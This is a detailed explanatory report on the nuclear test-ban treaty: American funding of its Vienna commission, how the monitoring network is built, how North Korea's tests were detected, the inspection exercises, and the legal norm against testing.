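President Barack Obama came closest to trying. In Prague in April 2009, when Democrats held nearly 60 Senate seats, he promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". But he first sought approval of New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate approved it in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, after months of bargaining and a promise of about $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex over ten years. By then the Democrats had lost seats in the midterm elections. The administration had wanted the Academy's second report partly for the coming debate on the test ban, but it appeared in March 2012, when a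 debate was no longer in prospect.

A second defeat would also do more harm than the first. Opponents could use it to argue that the United States should withdraw its signature, and other States that have not ratified would have a new reason to wait. An administration that supports the Treaty but cannot count on 67 votes is therefore better off not asking the Senate for another vote.

| Administration | Position on the Treaty | Dealings with the Commission |
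|---|---|---|
| Clinton, to January 2001 | Signed it, lost the Senate vote | Helped to found it and paid |
| George W. Bush, 2001 to 2009 | Opposed ratification | Withheld inspection money, ran up arrears, lost its vote |
| Obama, 2009 to 2017 | Promised to seek ratification, never called a vote | Returned to inspection work and gave extra money |
| Trump, 2017 to 2021 | Declared that it would not seek ratification | Kept paying, under limits set by Congress |
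| Biden, 2021 to 2025 | Supported ratification, never called a vote | Kept paying |
| Trump, since January 2025 | Has threatened to resume testing | Paid part of the 2025 bill |

The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear strategy rejected ratification but promised continued support for the Commission and its monitoring system. Joe Biden reversed the position on ratification, but Kommersant notes that the change stayed on paper. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing. Kimball said that, as of September 2026, the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume testing, although he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

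### Reasons to pay for a rejected treaty

The clearest account of why officials who disliked the Treaty still wanted to fund the Commission dates from 2007, when the Bush administration was divided over the Commission. Intelligence officials and some civil servants told The Washington Times that the United States had no access to sensitive places such as China and Iran. American seismometers elsewhere could detect the tremor from a test there, but much of the other evidence could come only from stations in or near those countries. The Commission could build such stations because the host governments had signed the Treaty. Kimball gave the example of Turkmenistan, on Iran's border, where the Commission still had a station to build.

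When North Korea conducted a nuclear test in October 2006, seismic signals revealed an explosion within minutes but could not prove that it was nuclear. The Commission credited its station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, some 7,000 km away, with detecting traces of radioactive gas that confirmed the explosion was nuclear.

The United States has its own worldwide detection network, run by the Air Force, but it can seldom publish what that network finds without revealing how it works. The Commission in Vienna, by contrast, shares its data with every signatory. Russia alone hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and sends their measurements to the Commission, Floyd told Kommersant. A government trying to persuade others that a test took place can therefore cite data its opponents also hold.

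The United States pays little for what it gets from membership. Its share is 22% of members' contributions, or about one dollar for every $3.50 from the other members. Membership also gives it staff posts and a say over technical priorities. In 2007, one official wanted "our eyes and ears" in the organization and said that no American could work there until the United States had paid off its debt.

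Most of the political appointees dealing with the subject were unmoved. Their one strong argument was that the United States, as a signatory, would receive the data whether it paid or not. That makes each year's payment hard to justify by that year's data. The case for paying is that stations eventually stop sending measurements if nobody repairs them. Officials in Vienna also feared that other governments would follow the American example and withhold their own dues.

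### From withheld inspection money to the lost vote

The Bush administration first broke with the Commission in 2001, when it told the other members that it would stop supporting preparations for on-site inspections because it doubted that inspections would work. From 2002 it withheld the corresponding part of its dues, about $800,000 of roughly $23 million a year.

The larger debt built up for other reasons. In 2006 the State Department asked Congress for only $14 million, citing cuts across the whole budget. The next year it meant to ask for more, but missed the deadline for sending revised figures to the White House budget office. Congress approved $14 million, but by mid-May 2007 the United States had not sent even that to Vienna, for reasons The Washington Times could not establish.

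By then the United States owed $38 million and had lost its vote. The inspection money can account for less than $5 million of that debt, so policy explains at most about an eighth of it. The rest came from low budget requests, a missed deadline and indifference that made these easy to overlook. Congressional staff said at the time that only a few people on Capitol Hill knew about the subject.

The administration asked for $18 million for 2008, still $5 million short of a normal year's dues. Kimball urged Congress to add $10 million so that the United States could recover its vote. The United States later regained its vote and was taking part in the Commission's ballots by 2020.

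Under Obama, American experts rejoined the inspection work in 2009, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton attended that year's Article XIV conference, the first in ten years with an American delegation. In 2011 the administration promised about $34 million on top of its dues, mostly to rebuild an underwater listening station near the Crozet Islands, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean. The sum was close to the 2007 debt, but it came as gifts for particular projects, so the United States decided what it would pay for.

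### The 2017 bills and the conditions Congress sets

In September 2016 the Obama administration secured a UN Security Council resolution that urged all States to refrain from nuclear testing and called on States that had not ratified the treaty to do so. Many Republicans saw it as a way to bind the United States to a treaty the Senate had rejected. In February 2017 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Joe Wilson introduced bills to cut off money for the Commission, except for the monitoring system, and to declare that the resolution created no obligation for the United States. The bills did not pass on their own, but Congress included a version of them in the defence policy act for 2018.

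Thomas DiNanno writes in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that during the Biden administration the limit let American money support the monitoring system but not overheads in Vienna, such as salaries, contracts and computer upgrades. He credits "a few stalwarts in Congress" with keeping the limit when Democrats and arms control groups wanted the United States to pay without conditions.

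The limit restricts the Commission less than it appears to, because monitoring takes up far more than 22% of the budget. The Secretariat can count all the American money towards stations and use other members' dues for salaries. DiNanno himself writes that the United States "continues to fully fund" the Commission, at $29 million a year. The condition still gives Congress a say in how the money is used, and it would matter a great deal if other large contributors copied it, because the Commission also has to pay its overheads.

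### Payments in 2025 and 2026

The United States had paid only part of its 2025 bill by the end of that year, according to the Commission's lists. Its 22% share of the $139.3 million budget was about $31 million. The shortfall from all members was about $22 million, so the United States must have paid at least $8 million, and probably a few million more, since other governments were also behind.

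The United States had paid nothing for 2026 by 21 June, and it was still missing from the list of payers that CTBTO published on 23 August. That list names 95 States that had paid in full and 27 that had paid in part. Argentina, Bahrain, Cambodia and Egypt had completed their payments since June, while China and Russia had still paid only part.

A blank in August is not unusual, because the American financial year starts on 1 October and since the 1980s the United States has paid many international organizations late in the calendar year, after the next year's money becomes available. The unpaid part of the 2025 bill is more serious. Unless the United States has since settled it, the country has probably been without a vote under the 365-day rule since early 2026. The public lists cover only the current year's bill and do not show which States have lost their votes.

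The Commission has done better than the United Nations in securing US funding. *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (Amiri and Lee, 2026) reports that the Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025. It made one payment of $160 million in February 2026, and in August it told Congress that it planned to send $850 million more, mostly for the regular budget. A former UN official quoted in The Korea Times' *US plans $725 mil. payment towards its large UN debt* (2026) expected the United States to lose its General Assembly vote in January 2027 if it paid nothing further.

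The United States and China together owe 45% of the budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). Washington values the agency's work highly, so its arrears to the Commission look more like part of a general American policy towards international bodies than a judgement on the test ban. China, however, paid the Commission's 2025 bill in full.

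On 3 February 2026 Congress enacted a 2026 budget for the State Department and foreign programmes with far more money than the president had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2025, updated May 2026). For 2027 the administration has requested $37.8 billion for a similar group of programmes. That is 29.1% less than the 2026 total, according to the service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*. The Commission's dues are less than a thousandth of this request, so neither total shows how much it will receive. The experience of 2007 also suggests that the State Department can fail to send money that Congress has approved.

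### The Hudson Institute's case for paying less

DiNanno's report argues that the Treaty has not achieved what its supporters claim. Fewer tests have not led to fewer weapons, as Russia has modernized its arsenal, China's is growing without limits, and North Korea's programme continues. These points are true, but they are a weak argument about the dues, because the Treaty bans explosions without limiting the number of weapons, and the money pays for detecting explosions.

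He also maintains that the United States has no obligations toward the Treaty under international law, because the Bush administration publicly disowned them and a later president cannot restore them without ratification. That claim is disputed. The Bush administration said it would not seek ratification, but it never sent the UN a formal notice like the one it sent in 2002 to disown the International Criminal Court. In any case, the duty to pay dues comes separately from the Commission's founding resolution, which requires every signatory to pay until it gives up its signature. To stop owing dues, a government would have to leave the Commission and lose its right to the data.

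DiNanno's strongest point is about what he calls double billing. The Defense Department spends millions of dollars a year running the monitoring stations on American soil, while the United States also pays dues that support everyone else's. He says few other countries, if any, do both. He proposes that the United States bear 22% of the upkeep of its stations and that the Commission refund the rest. For example, if the stations cost $10 million a year, the United States would save $7.8 million.

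This is partly fair. The founding resolution lets the Commission pay for running stations, and members can already deduct the cost of agreed work from their bills. But host States are supposed to pay for their own auxiliary seismic stations, so the United States is less unusual than he suggests. It also has military reasons to run some of these stations itself, so a refund on those would make other members pay for equipment it would probably keep anyway.

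DiNanno also wants the Commission to hold governments responsible for keeping their stations running. He cites a Russian station that stopped sending data after a failed missile test in 2019, and a 2020 State Department finding that China often blocked data from its stations. The complaint is fair, but the Commission cannot compel any State to transmit data until the Treaty is in force. Withholding American dues would not give the Commission that power and might encourage other States to neglect their stations too.

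Finally, DiNanno accuses Floyd of breaking a promise to confront Russia and China over suspected tests. Floyd replied, in a passage DiNanno quotes, that he knew of no detailed evidence the United States had shared to support the accusation. The Commission has no authority to rule that a State has cheated. If its head made such accusations on one member's word, the accused governments would have a reason to stop sending data, including the data that American officials wanted in 2007.

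DiNanno has since joined the second Trump administration as under secretary of state for arms control, and in February 2026 he publicly accused China of conducting the 2020 test. He is now well placed to press for the refund in Vienna, but to get it he would have to persuade other members to pay more while they have frozen the budget and the United States has yet to pay its own bill.

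## Building and running the verification system before the Treaty applies

The Commission needs the host government's consent to have a monitoring station built, completed and kept running. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories. The network recorded six nuclear tests while it was still incomplete. So far, the Commission has only rehearsed the inspections that would follow such a recording.

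The plan includes 170 seismic stations, 11 hydroacoustic stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 radionuclide stations that catch radioactive particles on filters. Forty of these radionuclide stations will also measure radioactive xenon. The laboratories re-examine samples from the radionuclide stations. Analysts can use sound and vibration to work out when and where something exploded, but only radioactivity lets them confirm that the explosion was nuclear.

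### The life of a station

An annex to the Treaty's Protocol lists the planned monitoring stations by country and place. One of them, IS35, an infrasound station near Tsumeb in northern Namibia, is already on its second set of equipment. Namibia has been a member of the Commission from the start because it signed the Treaty in 1996, and it ratified the Treaty in 2001 (CTBTO, 2025). Pakistan is also on the list but has not signed, so the Commission can only ask it to cooperate.

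The next step is a facility agreement with the host State, which the founding resolution authorises the Secretariat to negotiate using a standard model. The agreement covers maintenance and upgrades, and exempts the Commission from taxes and customs duties. The host has no deadline for signing. According to CTBTO's annual report, 50 of the 89 host States had signed a facility agreement or a similar arrangement by the end of 2025, and 42 of these were in force. The eight States whose agreements were not in force may be awaiting parliamentary approval, since tax exemptions often need a law.

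A missing agreement slows the work but does not always stop it. In 2025 the Secretariat delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries, so at least 21 of those countries received equipment without an agreement in force. Indonesia's agreement took effect only that year, although its stations had sent data to Vienna before then. Without an agreement, the Commission depends more on the goodwill of the local customs office, and a detector held at the border can keep a station offline for months.

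The Secretariat then surveys the site and has the station built. For an infrasound station, surveyors look for power, a data link and shelter from the wind, which can drown out the signal. The founding resolution lets the Commission pay for this work and set the specifications. The host country controls the land, permits and visas, and can delay the project by withholding them. China signed the Treaty in 1996, but the Commission could not certify the Chinese infrasound station IS16 until 2025.

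A station counts as installed when its equipment is in place and testing can begin. To certify it, the Commission must find that it meets all the technical specifications and performs well enough. The founding resolution calls for procedures to authenticate the data. Stations attach a digital signature to their recordings so staff in Vienna can tell if anyone has altered them. This matters because the operator is often an institute of the State that the station helps to monitor.

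After certification, the local operator runs the station, normally under a contract paid for by the Commission. The contract gives the Commission some influence over the operator, but if it stopped paying a poor one, it might lose the station's data altogether. Host countries must pay for auxiliary seismic stations themselves. Three broken auxiliary stations in Indonesia and Kazakhstan resumed work in 2025 with help from the EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan.

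The stations constantly need repairs. In 2025 the Secretariat helped maintain more than 130 stations, in person or remotely, and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were close to failing. Its staff train the operators whenever they visit, which reduces the need for later visits.

When a station's main equipment wears out, the Commission replaces it and reviews the station's certification, a step it calls revalidation. IS35 went through both in 2025. It was one of 62 such projects that year, of which the Commission finished 13. Another is in Turkmenistan, where the Commission is now renewing a station it had not yet built in 2007. Work on some other stations on the Treaty's list has not started, and renewal and construction compete for the same frozen budget.

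### The missing stations

CTBTO's figures for 31 December 2025 show how far each part of the network had come:

| Type | Planned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Contract under negotiation | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
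| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **All stations** | **321** | **293** | **8** | **2** | **5** | **13** |

The equipment for xenon is further behind. The Commission had certified 26 of the 40 planned systems and only five of the 16 laboratories for analysing noble gases, which include xenon.

The network grew quickly at first and then slowed. The figures below do not all measure the same thing, because a station can send data before it has its certificate:

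| Date | State of the network |
|---|---|
| March 1997 | The Secretariat opens, with no certified stations |
| October 2006 | About 60% operational |
| September 2008 | 232 stations certified (72%) |
| May 2009 | About 75% operational |
| Early 2013 | More than 85% of all 337 facilities running |
| End of 2025 | 293 stations certified (91%) |

The Commission certified about 20 stations a year until September 2008, and fewer than four a year after that. In 2025 it certified one. The Secretariat had expected 85 to 90% of the stations to be complete by 2009, according to Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*, which also warned that further progress would depend on a few countries that had not signed or ratified the Treaty.

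A country's position on the Treaty is a poor guide to its behaviour as a host. Russia withdrew its ratification in late 2023, but the last of its 32 facilities was certified that December. China has never ratified, but it hosted the only station certified in 2025. Money and engineering do not easily explain why nobody has started work on 13 stations, because the Commission has built in Antarctica and on remote islands. For most of the 13, the more likely obstacle is a government that does not want a station or has more urgent concerns.

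### What provisional operation means

Most of the network already operates as it would if the Treaty were in force. Stations send measurements to Vienna over satellite, mobile and land links, mostly in near real time. The International Data Centre processes them much as the Arlington prototype did, first by computer and then with analysts. It gives every signatory access to the raw data and the results.

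In 2025 the members' technical working group approved a new program, NET-VISA, as the starting point for the analysts' work. It uses Bayesian statistics to find the most probable set of events, combining the incoming signals with earlier knowledge, such as where earthquakes usually happen.

The system is provisional in other ways too. The plan for bringing the data centre into full service has seven phases, and in 2025 the Commission was still drafting the tests for the sixth. The links to the stations were available 96.6% of the time, against a target of 99.5%. The Secretariat blamed long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites, without which the figure would have been 99.6%.

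The Centre has also worked more slowly than the Treaty would require. CTBTO reports that analysts sped up their work to meet the Treaty's deadlines after North Korea's first test in 2006, and sent out a detailed analysis two days later. Speeding up for important events was a sensible compromise, but it depends on someone noticing that an event is important, and North Korea had announced its test in advance.

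Members disagree about how fully the system should run before entry into force. The founding resolution allows provisional operation only as "necessary", and members who want to spend less take that to mean little more than testing.

Those who want fuller operation reply that a system cannot be ready on the first day if it has been switched off. Operators lose their skills, equipment decays unnoticed, and data that a station did not record cannot be recovered later. The resolution does not set a level of service, so members cannot settle the argument by reading it. The strongest practical evidence for continuous operation comes from North Korea.

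### North Korea's six tests

The network detected every one of North Korea's declared tests. The table combines several CTBTO accounts with outside estimates of the explosions' size:

| Test | Stations that recorded it | First report to signatories | Estimated size | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | More than 20 seismic | In under two hours | About 0.6 kilotons | Xenon in Canada, two weeks later |
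| 25 May 2009 | More than 60 seismic | In about an hour and a half | A few kilotons | None found |
| 12 February 2013 | 94 seismic, 2 infrasound | Before North Korea's announcement | Several kilotons | Xenon in Japan and Russia, weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 27 seismic at first detection | In about an hour | Magnitude 4.85 | None confirmed |
| 9 September 2016 | | | About magnitude 5 | None confirmed |
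| 3 September 2017 | 36 seismic at first detection | In about an hour | Magnitude 6.1 | None confirmed |

The station counts for 2016 and 2017 cover only the first automatic detection, so they do not mean that fewer stations recorded the later tests. The early detections are more impressive because the network was only 60% operational in 2006, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Tests*. A single station, AS059 in western Kazakhstan, recorded all six tests from more than 3,000 miles away, according to WBGO (2017).

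Signatories had the location, depth, time and strength of North Korea's announced 2009 nuclear test at 02:24 GMT, and updates followed within two and four hours, according to the CTBTO's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* (2009).

The Commission reports magnitudes, which measure ground motion on a logarithmic scale. The 2017 test measured 1.25 units higher than the January 2016 test, so it shook the ground about 18 times as strongly. Converting magnitude into tons of TNT requires assumptions about the rock and the depth of the explosion, so published yields differ. The figures for 2009 and 2013 come from American intelligence and appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Nuclear Weapons Activity* (2017).

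The location estimates also became more precise as the network grew. According to CTBTO (2013), analysts could place the 2006 test within an area of 880 square kilometres, the 2009 test within 265 and the 2013 test within 181. All three areas are smaller than the 1,000 square kilometres that the Treaty allows inspectors to search.

Proving that the explosions were nuclear was much harder. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so only about a sixth remains after two weeks. Some underground tests release hardly any gas, and factories that make medical isotopes also emit xenon. In March 2013 the Commission reported that its stations had found no gas from the February test. It later confirmed xenon at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia. The Commission runs three transportable detectors in Japan to learn what xenon levels are normal.

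North Korea's tests were a fairly easy case for the seismic stations. It used a known site and announced the tests, so analysts knew where to look and did not have to convince anyone that the events were explosions. A government trying to hide a test would choose its place and method more carefully.

### The threshold and the gap below it

The designers wanted the network to detect an explosion of 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. Robert Floyd told Kommersant that it can now detect 500 tonnes worldwide, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The network can detect smaller explosions in regions with many stations nearby. The 2006 test, at about 600 tonnes, was below the design figure, but the network recorded it with two-fifths of its stations still missing.

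Floyd expects further improvement from better sensors and from artificial intelligence, which already helps analysts pick out faint signals. But he said the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, which the Treaty also bans, because it was not designed to. The very small test that the United States accuses China of carrying out in 2020 would fall in this range.

For explosions below the threshold, Floyd relies on the Treaty's other tools. States can take confidence-building measures, such as reporting large chemical blasts, and some of these can begin before entry into force. Until then, states cannot formally demand an explanation under the Treaty or send inspectors. The verification system therefore lacks these legal powers for the small explosions its instruments are least able to detect. Their absence also limits what the network can prove about larger events,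 because magnitude alone is not evidence that an explosion was nuclear, and the radioactive gas may never escape.

### Rehearsing inspections in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

Once the Treaty is in force, its Executive Council will have 96 hours to decide on a request for an inspection. If it approves, up to 40 inspectors must arrive within six days. They need to hurry because the xenon is decaying and the small aftershocks of an underground explosion soon die away. They may search for 25 days before they report, and the whole inspection can last up to 130 days.

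The Commission has tried out this procedure in three large exercises:

| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 200 | About 200 | About 250 |
| Equipment | Over 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes | About 150 tonnes |
| Inspection area | 1,000 km² | 1,000 km² | Close to 1,000 km² |
| Result | No sign of a recent nuclear explosion | Xenon and argon from a staged test | Still under way in early November |

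#### Kazakhstan, 2008

In September 2008 inspectors searched part of Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site, in an exercise in which a fictional State called Arcania had set off a bomb. The Secretariat spent about $6 million on the exercise. The inspectors used ten techniques, and their sensors detected blasts that local people had set off with only kilograms of explosive. They also found traces of Soviet tests more than 20 years old. CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* describes the first field use of a Chinese detector for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the rock.

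For safety and security reasons, Kazakhstan, the host country, did not allow the team to take soil samples, so the organisers had to invent some of the laboratory results. Arms Control Today reports that modern generators also failed repeatedly on the local diesel fuel, cutting off the camp's electricity.

The hardest argument was over access. Arcania declared four square kilometres off-limits, as the Treaty permits, and then tried to restrict movement outside that area. The team leader, Wang Jun, threatened to leave. The two sides agreed on a flight over the area with radiation detectors. Arcania turned out to have been preparing a test when an earthquake struck. Wang called the scenario "very dubious", because the Treaty does not ban preparations. John Walker, who played Arcania's chief negotiator, replied that a real team might also find nothing and would still have to search thoroughly.

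The exercise also exposed gaps in the rules. The draft inspection manual had grown to 766 pages by 2005, and members agreed on a 174-page version for use only in the exercise. Participants still disagreed over whether the inspected State could comment on a report before it went to Vienna, and over what to do with information collected by accident.

#### Jordan, 2014

In the exercise near the Dead Sea, the organisers set off three chemical explosions and added radioactive gas to some of the samples so that the inspectors would have something to find (Mackby, 2015, *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*). The inspectors used 15 of the Treaty's 17 techniques, leaving out drilling and one seismic method. They marked 29 places of interest and narrowed these down to two, one of them an old quarry. Soil gas at the quarry contained argon-37 and two forms of xenon.

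The fictional host, Maridia, denied everything, blaming an earthquake and a plant making medical isotopes. The argon was weak evidence on its own because calcium-rich limestone could explain it, but the xenon was much harder to explain away. The team reported its findings without judging whether Maridia had broken the ban, since only the States Parties may decide that.

Experts told Mackby that some inspectors had missed obvious clues and that the team should have taken more samples. A camera and several radiation detectors broke down, probably because nobody had used them often enough while they were in storage. In CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, Walker, who led the evaluation, nevertheless reported clear improvements over the 2008 exercise. The US government, which had stayed away in 2008, sent experts this time. The Secretariat spent $10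 million, and the EU and ten countries gave another $10 million in money and equipment.

#### Namibia, 2026

The next large exercise took twelve years to arrange. In 2024 the Commission held a smaller rehearsal in Hungary, where 40 trainee inspectors searched an area of 382 square kilometres, according to CTBTO (2024). The full exercise was due in Sri Lanka in 2025, but in February of that year Sri Lanka told members it could not host. The Secretariat went back to an offer Namibia had made in 2022, and in May members agreed to negotiate with Namibia.

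The Namibian exercise began on 10 October 2026 and was due to run until 20 November. Nobody has used nuclear material. The organisers placed evidence in the desert, and participants play the inspectors, the inspected State and the countries that asked for the inspection. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) reports that the aims include checking whether the procedures, technology and international coordination are reliable enough for a real mission.

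The Commission trains inspectors nominated by governments instead of employing a permanent force. By the end of 2025 it had 140 on its roster and another 96 in training, from 74 States. Those in Namibia are training with a version of the manual that the Secretariat has kept unchanged for this purpose, while governments continue to argue over the full draft.

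## The norm against nuclear testing while the Treaty is not in force

Governments have almost stopped testing nuclear weapons, even though no test-ban treaty in force prohibits underground tests.

### The record since 1996

Between 1945 and the Treaty's opening for signature, governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions, an average of about 40 a year. In the thirty years since, there have been fewer than a dozen, Floyd told the UN General Assembly in August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The United States conducted more than half of all the tests.

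| State | Last test | Signed the Treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | October 1990 | Yes |
| Britain | November 1991 | Yes |
| United States | September 1992 | Yes |
| France | January 1996 | Yes |
| China | July 1996 | Yes |
| India | May 1998 | No |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | No |
| North Korea | September 2017 | No |

India tested on two days in May 1998, and Pakistan on two days later that month. If each day counts as one test, these four tests and North Korea's six make ten. Counting bombs gives a higher figure, because a State can set off several at once. The Soviet Union set off eight in its last test, in the Arctic.

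States that have not signed the Treaty conducted all ten nuclear tests since 1996, and no signatory has demonstrably tested since signing. This is weaker evidence for the effect of signing than it looks, because a government that wants to test has a good reason not to sign. India refused to sign in 1996 and tested less than two years later.

### National moratoria

A moratorium is a State's own pledge not to test. The five recognised nuclear powers have had moratoria since the 1990s, and India and Pakistan have had them since 1998, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. North Korea announced one in 2018, but Kim Jong Un said at the start of 2020 that he no longer felt bound by it. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

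A State can sometimes legally bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so by announcing that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, because France had intended to commit itself. It would be hard to show the same intention today, because governments call their moratoria voluntary and Russia says that its own depends on what the United States does.

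States can also disagree about what counts as a test under the moratoria. The five powers understand the Treaty to prohibit any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but the text does not define "explosion". The United States has accused Russia of experiments that produce such a reaction and release a little nuclear energy, but Russia denies testing.

### The duty of a State that has signed

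Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a State to refrain from acts that would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty it has signed, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The duty also applies to States that have consented to be bound by a treaty not yet in force, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

Floyd relies on this duty when he says, as in his interview with Kommersant, that 188 States have already committed not to test. The other eight of the 196 States that could join include the three that have tested since 1996.

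The usual argument is that even one small test would "defeat" the CTBT, although the treaty is meant to last for ever, because its central aim is to have no explosions at all. A State also cannot undo a test the way it can make up a missed payment.

The delay is a bigger difficulty, because the Treaty could have entered into force in 1998. A ratifying State could argue that the delay is now "undue" and that the second clause no longer applies. Supporters can reply that the State also signed, and that the first clause has no time limit. On that reading, Russia remained under much the same legal obligation after withdrawing its ratification in 2023, because it kept its signature.

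The American position is less clear. At the UN in 2025 the United States said it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". The word "currently" suggests a postponement, and Washington has never sent the UN a notice that it will not join. DiNanno denied in his Hudson Institute report that the United States has any such obligations, but in February 2026 he accused China of hiding tests because it knew that they "violate test ban commitments". China has not ratified the Treaty either, so to hold both views he would have to argue that the United States has disowned its signature and China has not.

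### Is there a customary rule against testing?

Customary law binds States whether or not they have signed a treaty. A customary rule exists if States generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it. If the test ban had become custom, it would also bind India, Pakistan and North Korea, though any of them would be exempt if it could show that it had objected consistently while the rule was forming.

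The practice of not testing is easy to demonstrate. Of the nine States believed to have nuclear weapons, only North Korea has tested this century, and most countries that have not signed the Treaty have never tested. Governments' responses to accusations also support the norm. In 1986 the International Court of Justice reasoned that a State which defends its conduct by denying the facts or claiming an exception tends to confirm the rule. Russia and China have both denied accusations of testing, and neither has claimed a right to test in secret.

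It is much harder to prove that States believe the law already requires them not to test. They usually ask each other to "maintain" voluntary moratoria, which would make little sense if testing were already illegal. The Court has held that the practice of the States most affected by a rule is particularly important. Here those States are the nuclear powers, and the United States and Russia have both said publicly that they may test again. General Assembly resolutions in favour of the Treaty cannot by themselves prove that States believe testing is illegal. In 1996 the Court found no customary ban on using nuclear weapons, despite many Assembly resolutions against their use, because a number of States still relied on nuclear deterrence.

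The case against a customary rule is stronger for now, at least for underground tests. Atmospheric tests are different because no State has carried one out since China did in 1980, and the 1963 treaty banning them has long been in force.

### Resolution 2310 and the Security Council

The UN Security Council has supported the norm twice in general terms. Resolution 1887 of 2009 called on all States to refrain from testing and to join the Treaty. Resolution 2310, adopted on 23 September 2016, was the first to deal with the CTBT alone. It reaffirmed the norm against test explosions, called on the eight Annex 2 States that had not yet ratified the Treaty to do so, and urged all States to give the Commission full financial and technical support. Forty-two States, including Israel, sponsored it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing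 and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaigners.

Eight days earlier, the Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, had issued a joint statement that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the Treaty, and the resolution took note of it. After that statement, those five states at least could no longer argue that a single test was too minor to breach Article 18. The campaigners conclude that all signatories already have a legal duty not to test. That is a fair reading of Article 18, but the duty comes from the Vienna Convention, not from the resolution.

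The Council passed the resolution by 14 votes to none. Egypt abstained, objecting broadly that the text put pressure on States without nuclear weapons and did too little on disarmament. Egypt is one of the States that the Council urged to ratify. Republicans in the US Congress feared that the resolution would bind the United States. The wording does not support this, because the Council only "urges" and "calls upon" States, and did not use its power to impose obligations under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

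It did use that power against North Korea. In its first resolution after the 2006 test, the Council demanded that North Korea conduct no more tests, and it responded to each later test with further sanctions:

| Test | Resolution | Days later | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1718 | 5 | Ban on trade in heavy arms and on luxury goods |
| May 2009 | 1874 | 18 | Wider arms embargo, cargo inspections |
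| February 2013 | 2094 | 23 | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| January 2016 | 2270 | 56 | Limits on mineral exports, inspection of all cargo |
| September 2016 | 2321 | 82 | Cap on coal exports |
| September 2017 | 2375 | 8 | Cap on oil products, ban on textile exports |

All six votes were unanimous, so China and Russia supported punishing a country that had never signed the Treaty. North Korea is therefore under a binding ban on testing, imposed by the Council rather than the Treaty. When India and Pakistan tested in 1998, the Council condemned the tests and demanded that they stop, but imposed no sanctions.

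The Council might not react the same way to a seventh North Korean test. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions after a series of missile launches, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the experts who monitored existing sanctions.

### Russia withdraws its ratification, 2023

The Russian parliament voted in October 2023 to withdraw Russia's ratification of the Treaty, and President Vladimir Putin signed the law in early November. Russian officials presented the step as restoring parity with the United States, which had declared under Trump that it would not seek ratification. They said Russia would not test as long as the United States did not.

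Little changed in practice. Russia kept its signature and the national laws that carry out the Treaty. It still runs its monitoring stations and sends the data to Vienna. Floyd visited the newest station in early 2026. Russian experts are also taking part in the exercise in Namibia.

The damage was mainly political. Other governments could no longer ask the United States and China why they had not ratified as Russia had, and Russia had shown that a state can withdraw its ratification. Many governments were reluctant to say so. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that the European Union wanted members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to "strongly regret" the withdrawal, while the non-aligned countries preferred not to single out Russia.

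### The American announcement, October 2025

On 30 October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Puzzlingly, he gave the order to the Department of War. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Department of Energy does the country's nuclear testing, and that it tests all the time without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests, and later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. A few days after the announcement, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

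Putin reacted within a week by telling his officials to draw up proposals on whether to start preparing for tests. Russia has otherwise kept its stated position that it will test if the United States does. Two conditional moratoria can weaken each other in this way, because each side can cite the other's preparations as a reason to make its own before either has broken its promise.

Shortly afterwards the United States cast the only vote against the yearly resolution on the Treaty in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

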